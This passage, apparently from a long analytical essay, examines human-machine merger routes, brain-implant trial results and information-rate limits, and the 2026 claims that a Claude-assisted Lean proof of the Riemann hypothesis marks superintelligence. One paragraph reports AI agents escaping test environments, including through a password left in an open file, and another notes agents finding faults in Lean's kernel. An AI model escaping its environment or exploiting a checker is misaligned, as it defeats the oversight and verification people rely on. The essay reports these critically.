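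A chatbot on a phone is always at hand too, but its users have good reason to check its answers, and its developer can change it overnight. Some philosophers also reject the argument about Otto. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it.

Clark may be right that notebooks and even phones can be part of a person's mind, but this kind of merging offers little protection against being overtaken. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it, whereas an AI can do the reasoning while its user merely approves the result. Whether we then call the AI part of the user's mind or a separate adviser is largely a matter of wording. It is more useful to ask whether the user can tell when the AI is wrong, and what they could still do without it.

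### The global brain and evolutionary transitions

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, expects superintelligence to emerge from the whole network of people and computers, which he calls the global brain. Connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed a web that would learn in a similar way, strengthening the links people often follow and letting unused ones fade. The network could then become better at solving problems than anyone in it. Heylighen argued in a 2012 paper that an AI shut away from the world could not become this capable, because intelligence develops through interaction with an environment.

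In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) compare growing human dependence on AI to earlier transitions in which separate organisms became one. The best-known example is a bacterium that came to live inside another cell over a billion years ago. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. Neither partner can now live without the other, and they reproduce together, so natural selection acts on the whole cell.

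Mitochondria pass from a mother to her children, but people and AI don't yet reproduce together in this way. Companies copy AI models whether or not the users have children. Natural selection also requires competitors, and there is only one global brain. Families or companies with their own AI systems would be better candidates, if the successful ones passed on both their people's habits and their machines.

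Even a complete merger might leave one partner with very little of its own. Human mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, have kept only 37 genes, while many free-living bacteria have thousands. Vinge mentions a less comforting precedent, Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to self-copying crystals. In Cairns-Smith's theory, organic material eventually replaced the crystals.

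Policy Horizons Canada's *Exploring Biodigital Convergence* (2020) uses a much broader idea of fusion. The organisation studies possible futures for the Canadian government, though its reports don't necessarily represent the government's views. It describes three forms of convergence:

- Biological and digital systems physically combine.
- Biology and computing advance together, because progress in one makes progress in the other possible.
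- People begin to think about living and digital systems in similar terms.

According to the foreword, the result could change how people work, live and "even evolve as a species". A follow-up, *Biodigital Today and Tomorrow* (2022), cites the rapid development of mRNA vaccines as an example, and in *The biodigital convergence* (2024) the organisation calls convergence "a present reality". That is true on such a broad definition, but a vaccine designed with the help of computers doesn't make anyone more intelligent. This kind of convergence could therefore continue for decades without affecting whether machines overtake people.

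### Uploading

Uploading is the furthest from practice. In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the connections behave or change with experience.

In the essay that contains his argument for superintelligence, Chalmers compares ways of merging with machines. A machine could scan a brain and build a copy, or surgeons could replace neurons with electronic parts one at a time while the person stayed conscious. He is more confident that the original person would survive the gradual method. He also suspects that people who want to keep up with machines will eventually have to give up their biological brains. Even then, their minds would still have the design of a human mind, and a mind designed from scratch might be easier to improve.

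### What could implants do in 2026?

Of the four, only implants are in clinical trials. The participants have paralysis or severe speech problems, and the implants are meant to restore abilities they have lost.

Neuralink gave its first patient a brain implant in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own announcements, reports that 21 participants had joined by January 2026 and that they use the implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms. Several participants reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person transmits with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants also typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company is aiming for 140 words per minute in a new trial for people who have lost their speech.

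Independent researchers have published more detailed results about fewer people. Card and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When Harrell tries to speak, the system turns his brain activity into text. Over nearly two years, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute and judged 92 percent of his sentences at least mostly correct. In formal tests, the system got more than 99 percent of words right. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) adds that the system records from 256 electrodes, and that in an earlier study Harrell could use it only when a team member came to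 set it up.

A third group had two people with paralysis type by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

China approved the first brain implant for commercial use in March 2026, and a hospital in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July (China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026)). The device, NEO, helps people with spinal injuries move a hand, for example with a robotic glove. Its eight sensors rest on the membrane around the brain (Arora's *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026)). Researchers expect this placement to reduce the risk of bleeding, tissue damage and scarring.

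Neuralink's threads enter the brain itself. Some pulled out of the first patient's brain, and Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15 percent of his implant was still working. The company says signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after it changed its methods, and that the device has caused no serious harm. But 21 people are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each had a 13 percent chance of a serious complication, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none had one.

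By late November Neuralink had more than 30 participants. It announced that the US regulator had approved a pivotal trial, which collects evidence for a later decision on whether to allow sales (Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The implant remains experimental.

### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. He pointed to the risks of surgery, including infection and bleeding. Those risks may be reasonable for someone who can't speak, but probably not for a healthy person who wants to search the internet slightly faster.

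The usual reply is that surgery will become safer. NEO supports this because it stays outside the brain, but it also records less, with eight sensors compared to the 256 electrodes in Harrell's system. A device safe enough for healthy people may record too little to be worth having.

Bostrom also argued that healthy people can get most of the benefits from machines outside their bodies. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Musk, however, wants an implant to speed up the brain's output. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow."

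Bostrom's deepest objection is that the brain itself is the slow part. People can read a page much faster than they can understand a difficult argument on it. An implant cannot simply download the understanding, because each brain stores ideas in its own way. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly argues that a pianist's brain activity would be of little use to someone with different hands and muscles who had never practised.

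A brain might learn to use an implant in its own way, as it learns to use a hand. The typing trial provides some evidence for this. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster participant improved with practice from 30 or 40 characters per minute to 110, although the design of the decoding software stayed the same. But he learned a skill that other people already have, and he was still much slower than a good typist.

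### Is ten bits per second the limit?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how slowly people convey information. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second.

Typists might be limited by their fingers, so Zheng and Meister also look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Other tasks give between 5 and 50 bits per second, while the eye's light receptors capture more than a billion bits per second. They predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and that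 a telephone would work just as well.

Their method also lets us compare implants with ordinary communication:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second, at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by imagined finger movements, BrainGate trial | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing by imagined finger movements, Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
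| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

No implant in the table yet matches an ordinary speaker. Neuralink's cursor record of over 10 bits per second isn't directly comparable, because it comes from clicking on randomly chosen squares, which are less predictable than letters in text. If we treated every letter as equally likely, the slowest implant in the table would score 8.6 bits per second instead of 1.8. Vinge suggested that 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, but the speed this represents also depends on how many bits we count per character. It is 1,200 words per minute at one bit per character, but 150, or about the speed of speech, at the eight bits a computer typically uses to store a character.

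The comparison is good evidence that a faster connection won't let people express themselves thousands of times faster. If the true limit were 50 bits per second instead of 10, the conclusion would hardly change. But the comparison leaves several questions unanswered.

All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and brains. Jiang accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain and says that only experiments can show how fast it is. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out unconscious control of the body and would be far higher if it were included, though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing.

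*Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, by the implant maker Paradromics, replies that an implant may also need to record a great deal of data to work out a short message. This is a good reason to want more electrodes, but the benefit is accuracy rather than speed. The company reports that its device reached more than 200 bits per second in its own benchmark, which measures the device and not how quickly a patient can say something. Jiang adds that people have to choose what to express. An implant that also transmitted every word its user considered and rejected would send more data without communicating more.

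The limit also doesn't apply directly to Kurzweil's proposal. He wants to add new levels to the neocortex so that part of the thinking takes place in the cloud, and a limit measured in unmodified brains can't show that this is impossible. The much simpler implants in these trials read signals from a small area of the brain and add nothing to its capacity to think.

A brain implant can direct a lot of computer work by sending only a small amount of data. In November 2026 a Neuralink participant used his implant to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) notes that only one person had tested this prototype and that the company had published no figures for its speed or accuracy. But the extra power comes from Grok, and an able-bodied person could give it the same instructions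 by voice.

At 10 bits per second, someone awake for sixteen hours could contribute at most 72 kilobytes of decisions a day to a partnership with a machine. That could be enough to stay in charge, as the head of a large company does with a few emails, but not to do much of the thinking once the machine was far more capable.

### How long did human and computer chess teams last?

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov helped create "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In 1998 he drew a six-game advanced chess match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation.

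In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that weak players who worked well with their machines could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who worked less well with theirs. For several years, people cited this result as evidence that humans would still have a role alongside superior machines.

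The advantage has since mostly disappeared because chess programs became so strong that even the world champion would seldom improve on their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, nearly every game is now a draw. Humans may still improve the play slightly, but this rarely decides a game, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw.

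A simple example shows how a human partner can help a weaker game-playing program but hinder a stronger one. Suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in every 100 positions. Its human partner corrects 5 of them but wrongly overrules the program twice, so the team makes 7. A better program makes 1 mistake, which is too subtle for the partner to notice. If the partner still wrongly overrules it twice, the team makes 3 mistakes and plays worse than the program alone. The partner then does best by never interfering, which leaves the program playing by itself.

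So the partnership outlasted Deep Blue's victory by a decade or more, but only while people could recognise some of the machine's errors. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern outside chess when they combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Teams tended to do better than either partner alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

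People may remain useful for longer in most work than in chess. The rules of chess define winning, whereas people have to decide the goals of a business or a hospital. Frontier models also have uneven abilities, so they make many errors that an ordinary person can spot. And the law can require a human decision even where a machine would decide better. But a partnership that depends on legal protection will be under pressure from competitors who can do without it. Zheng and Meister imagine roads redesigned, once the last human driver has retired, for machines that process thousands of bits per second. They advise people to stay off those roads because they would be too slow.

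### Sudden or gradual, merged or replaced

People often contrast a sudden takeover by machines with a gradual merger, as if these were the only possibilities. But how quickly the change comes and what happens to humans are separate questions, and there are authors or examples for every combination:

| | Humans merge with machines | Machines overtake or replace humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Vinge, if networks or amplified people come first | Vinge, if AI comes first; Yudkowsky |
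| **Gradual** | Kurzweil; Heylighen; Rainey and Hochberg | Zheng and Meister's roads without human drivers |

Vinge took a clear position only on speed. He expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought its trigger might surprise even the researchers involved. He described some routes in which humans merge with machines and others in which machines overtake them. The best outcome he could imagine was for people to become their own successors.

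Yudkowsky expects AI to cause a sudden change that would by default kill everyone. The feedback loop he describes could also start with people who have brain implants, but he puts machines first because he expects them to improve much faster.

Kurzweil expects smooth growth and a merger. Heylighen also describes a gradual merger, as do the biologists Rainey and Hochberg, though the two biologists present it as a possibility rather than a forecast. The reasons all three give have little in common with Kurzweil's. His merger depends on people choosing to install a device, but the kind they describe could happen to people who never decided to merge.

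A merger could also turn into a replacement. If Kurzweil is right and human intelligence grows a millionfold by 2045, the biological brain will account for about a millionth of the total. Kurzweil would still call the result human, because it would have grown out of a person and kept that person's memories. Vinge was less sure, and wondered how much sympathy such a large mind could still feel for the person it once was.

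## Has the threshold already been crossed?

In 2026 several of the best-known people in the AI industry announced that the transition had happened, or at least begun. They used different terms, and for most of their claims they did not specify what would count as evidence.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Definition it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk | "We have entered the Singularity" | None |
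| March | Jensen Huang | "We've achieved AGI" | An AI that can run a billion-dollar business |
| May | Demis Hassabis | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | A process that begins before AGI exists |
| July | Sam Altman | Humanity is in the singularity | Probably the gradual process in his 2025 essay |
| 22 November | Elon Musk | Superintelligence has arrived | A machine that can solve a famous research problem |

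Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, made the easiest claim to check, because he was answering a question about running a billion-dollar business. Anyone who agrees with him should be able to name a business that an AI runs. But that business could owe its value to one popular product, and people could still do most of its work. An AI that ran it well might be unable to teach a class or read an X-ray, so Huang's test is much narrower than most definitions of AGI.

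Hassabis claimed the least, since "foothills" implies that the singularity itself is still ahead. Altman's claim fits his earlier essay, in which the takeoff has started but daily life goes on much as before. Someone who uses "singularity" to mean a long process can say that it has begun without claiming that any machine has surpassed people.

Musk's November claim deserves the most attention because he pointed to a specific event, a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to NDTV (2026), he said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, and he welcomed the world to the singularity.

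### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. For a trillion, it could not be more than about 1.1 million.

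In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the error in estimates of the number of primes to the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians can extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at all negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Any exception would allow larger errors in the estimates.

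On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, but no conventional paper. The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. It does not prove every broader version, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out.

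Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the date of the proof surprised them more than the result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested a proof found with AI might come in 2050. AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey also gave a date of about 2050 for problems of this kind. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast was still 2035 just before the announcement, but notes that many forecasters there don't update their answers often. Claude didn't expect a proof so soon either, and when asked, put the chance of one within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent.

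### What does a Lean check establish?

In Lean, a mathematician can write a proof so precisely that a small program called the kernel can check every step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without understanding the business.

A proof can pass the kernel and still not establish what its author claims. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained why on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

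- Does the code state the theorem that people have in mind?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof take advantage of a fault in Lean itself?

Stating a theorem correctly is harder than it sounds. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Authors can also prove less than readers assume. In October OpenAI published about 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

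The Lean and Mathlib communities answered Buzzard's questions for the Riemann proof within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge and Claude could not have substituted an easier one. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that it is correct.

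They used several checkers because Lean has had faults. Its creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in the kernel, and links to two August reports on such faults. One of the newer checkers, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that its method cannot accept a false theorem, provided the set theory behind it is consistent.

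Under heavy human supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked Claude's own work, and the proof of con-leche's reliability. This circularity is limited because the official kernel checked the reliability proof, and other programmers' checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that Claude is statistical software, while Lean's checker applies strict rules. For the result to be wrong, every checker would have to miss the error. Andrew Sutherland, who ran separate checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of that at about zero, according to Xataka.

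The theorem is therefore almost certainly true. But a Lean check doesn't show how anyone found the proof, how much computing power it took, whether the same system could solve a different problem, or why the theorem is true. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, said no human fully understood the proof yet.

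### Where does acceptance stand?

Mathematicians have begun to make the proof easier to understand. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and found no errors. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page account of the ideas with help from three AI systems, but several of its intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow.

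Two other accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did a significant part of the writing, and no independent human review of them was complete by early December, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offered a much shorter derivation, which leaves one of the bounds it needs unproved. Nobody has documented a fundamental error in the original. (News reports often say that it would fill 250,000 pages, but Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking about this.)

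Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. In early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that it had not decided whether Alpöge's proof could qualify, because "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The delay has more to do with the prize than with the proof, since a proof that a person had found alone would normally wait two years too.

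### How much of the work did Claude do?

Musk's inference that a machine is superintelligent requires the proof to be correct and the machine to have done most of the work that was beyond people.

Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had studied the tools he thought it might need. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says he wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. He guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

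The argument repeats a construction called a theta lift many times in a chain. To study a weighted count of the primes up to a number X, Claude suggested a chain about √X links long, or a thousand links if X is a million. Alpöge expected this idea alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". If his account is accurate, Claude contributed some of the central ideas as well as the routine calculations.

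The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. The decisive phase took about six weeks, although he had spent many years preparing for it. He admits that he does not yet understand all the mathematics in the proof.

It is still unclear how much of the work Claude did and how much Alpöge did. Claude was not working autonomously, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used. He used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders cannot repeat the attempt. Perhaps any good number theorist could have reached the proof with the same model, or perhaps only someone with Alpöge's preparation could have steered it to the right starting point. Anthropic could learn more by giving the model to several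 mathematicians with different amounts of expertise and asking each to work on an unsolved problem.

We also don't know that the problem was too hard for people. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival proof of more than 900 pages without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has many problems. If he can repair it, a single person will have solved the problem at almost the same time, and the AI proof will be weaker evidence of superhuman ability, though still impressive evidence of speed.

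### The replies

Yann LeCun replied to Musk the same day, calling today's AI "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet developers with billions of hours of training data still haven't built a level-5 self-driving car, which could drive anywhere a person could. Robots also can't match an eight-year-old at physical tasks.

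NDTV quotes several users who disagreed. One said that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training, a fair objection to the figure of 20 hours. Another said that driverless cars already carry paying customers and drive better than people. Even if that is right, it answers only half of LeCun's argument. Driving is one skill, and a superintelligence must far exceed people in virtually all domains. A system could fall short in one or two and still qualify, but one that couldn't use a body skilfully would fall short in cooking, nursing, building and many other activities.

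If superintelligence were defined to cover only mental work, LeCun's examples would matter less, but the claim would still fail on current evidence. In the same month, for instance, the best model on Google's benchmark of elementary questions got some of them wrong.

Gary Marcus objects that people who announce AGI or the singularity don't define it. Most of the claims in the table lack a definition. They may still be true, and other people can supply a definition to test them against, but the speaker can then say he meant something else. Huang's answer is the exception because the question he was asked included a test.

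The neuroscientist Anil Seth warns that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so people living through steady exponential growth may feel every year that they have reached a turning point. Their feeling is therefore not evidence of whether they have reached one.

Some of the excitement in 2026 was about AI agents that broke out of test environments or into other computers. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft, and separately Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, argue that people have mistaken security failures for runaway intelligence. If an agent escapes a test environment because an engineer left a password in an open file, the escape mainly shows that the environment was insecure, since almost any program that searches files could have done the same. An agent that escapes through a fault experts had missed for years has shown real skill. But neither escape would be an intelligence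 explosion, because neither produces a better AI.

Nick Bostrom raises the possibility that people could cross a horizon without noticing. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a very large black hole feels nothing unusual while crossing its horizon, even though return has become impossible. People might similarly lose the ability to control AI development while shops, schools and offices carry on as usual. Ordinary daily life is therefore only weak evidence against Altman's claim that we have crossed such a line, but it isn't evidence for the claim either, and anyone who makes it still needs to explain how they know.

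Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the proof more seriously than the other critics of AI companies do, but he treats it as a warning rather than a sign that the threshold has been crossed. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the result people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Yudkowsky compares the announcement to a private company saying it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, so the material isn't immediately deadly, but the same process could enrich it further.

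The comparison is stronger than it sounds, because most of the effort in enrichment goes into the early stages. A company with uranium at 15 percent has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. But everyone knows that the same machines can enrich it the rest of the way, whereas people disagree about whether the methods behind the proof extend to other fields.

Yudkowsky is right that naming the problem in advance makes the result better evidence. When an AI solves a problem that nobody had singled out, it may have succeeded because that problem was unusually easy for AI, and people may never hear about the many others it failed to solve. Neither objection would apply if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

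He also thinks that the methods should work for anything a developer can definitely test, including making AI better at AI research. This depends on how quick and reliable the test is. One Lean checker took 28 minutes to confirm all 17 million lines, and a proof that passes is almost certainly valid. Some AI work is similarly easy to check, such as a program that multiplies matrices faster. But a new training method may need a long and expensive experiment, and a model can score well on a benchmark without being more useful. The proof is therefore a good reason to expect rapid progress in the parts of AI research that computers can check quickly, and a weaker reason to expect it in the rest.

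Williams considers a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Such a world would fit the uneven abilities frontier models have shown so far. He doesn't claim to know whether the proof is evidence for this world or for the one Yudkowsky fears.

Mathematicians disagree about what the proof means for their subject. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental work. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, doesn't think the AI's proof is mathematics. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement for helicopters but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. She has a point if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding,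 but a capability threshold depends on whether AI can produce the proof, which it has done.

### The case for human-level AI

A 2026 comment in *Nature* made the more modest claim that AI already has human-level intelligence. This is easier to defend than Musk's claim because it requires a machine only to match people, not to surpass them all. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar argument in 2023, when the best models were much weaker.

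The main objection is that frontier models still lack abilities that nearly everyone has. In the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and LeCun's point about robots applies here too. Someone who thinks the threshold has been crossed can answer that some people also lack such abilities and still count as generally intelligent. A person with severe amnesia can't store new memories but may reason well about many subjects, and a person with paralysis can be a brilliant physicist.

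This is a good answer to anyone who says a mind without memory or movement can't be intelligent. It is less persuasive if "human-level" means that a machine can take over what a typical person does, since someone with severe amnesia could not do most jobs without a lot of help. So the claim in *Nature* is reasonable if it is about the range of problems a system can solve, but probably wrong if it covers everything a typical adult can do.

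### Testing the evidence against the definitions

Three of the verdicts below need some explanation.

Within a single domain, the proof comes closest to meeting Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. The standard requires a machine to outdo, in about a year, a decade's work by tens of thousands of experts, and Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks for the decisive phase. But nobody has organised tens of thousands of mathematicians to work on the Riemann hypothesis for a decade, so nobody knows whether they would have solved it. Claude also had an expert guide. Even without these two problems, the proof would not meet the full standard, which applies to virtually all domains.

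Vinge's definition is the hardest to apply, because it also covers people who become superhumanly intelligent through a close connection with computers. It is hard to say that Alpöge became more intelligent, even though he and Claude together did something that no person had managed in 167 years, because he typed instructions to a separate system and doesn't understand all of its answer. Vinge gives no test that would settle this. He also expected forecasts to fail, and in this case they did. After the proof, the chance implied by one prediction market that another famous problem, P versus NP, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent in about a week. But being wrong about mathematics by a decade or more is much less serious than being unable to predict anything.

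The transformation Kurzweil describes has not happened, but his definition refers to a whole period, and people living at its start might not recognise it. Mathematicians' working lives are changing very quickly, and Bridson told the BBC that mathematics is an early warning for the rest of science and society, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. If he is right, historians may date the beginning of Kurzweil's period to 2026.

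| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good: a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | Not met | The best models still fail some elementary questions, and an expert guided Claude to the proof |
| Vinge: technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, followed by a runaway | Undecidable for people working with AI; not met for machines alone | He gives no test for an amplified human, and nobody has shown that a runaway has begun |
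| Kurzweil: rapid change irreversibly transforms human life | Not met | Some professions are changing quickly, but human life as a whole is not yet transformed |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not met if physical jobs count; otherwise undecidable | Robots can't do most manual work, and nobody has shown that AI can do most desk jobs without supervision |
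| HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not met | One task that machines can't do is enough to fail, and there are many, such as wiring a new house |
| *From AGI to ASI*, AGI: the median human on most cognitive tasks | Probably met | Frontier models beat typical adults at many cognitive tasks, but nobody has compared them on a representative set |
| *From AGI to ASI*, superintelligence: better than tens of thousands of coordinated experts in virtually all domains | Not met | The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where Claude worked with a human expert |
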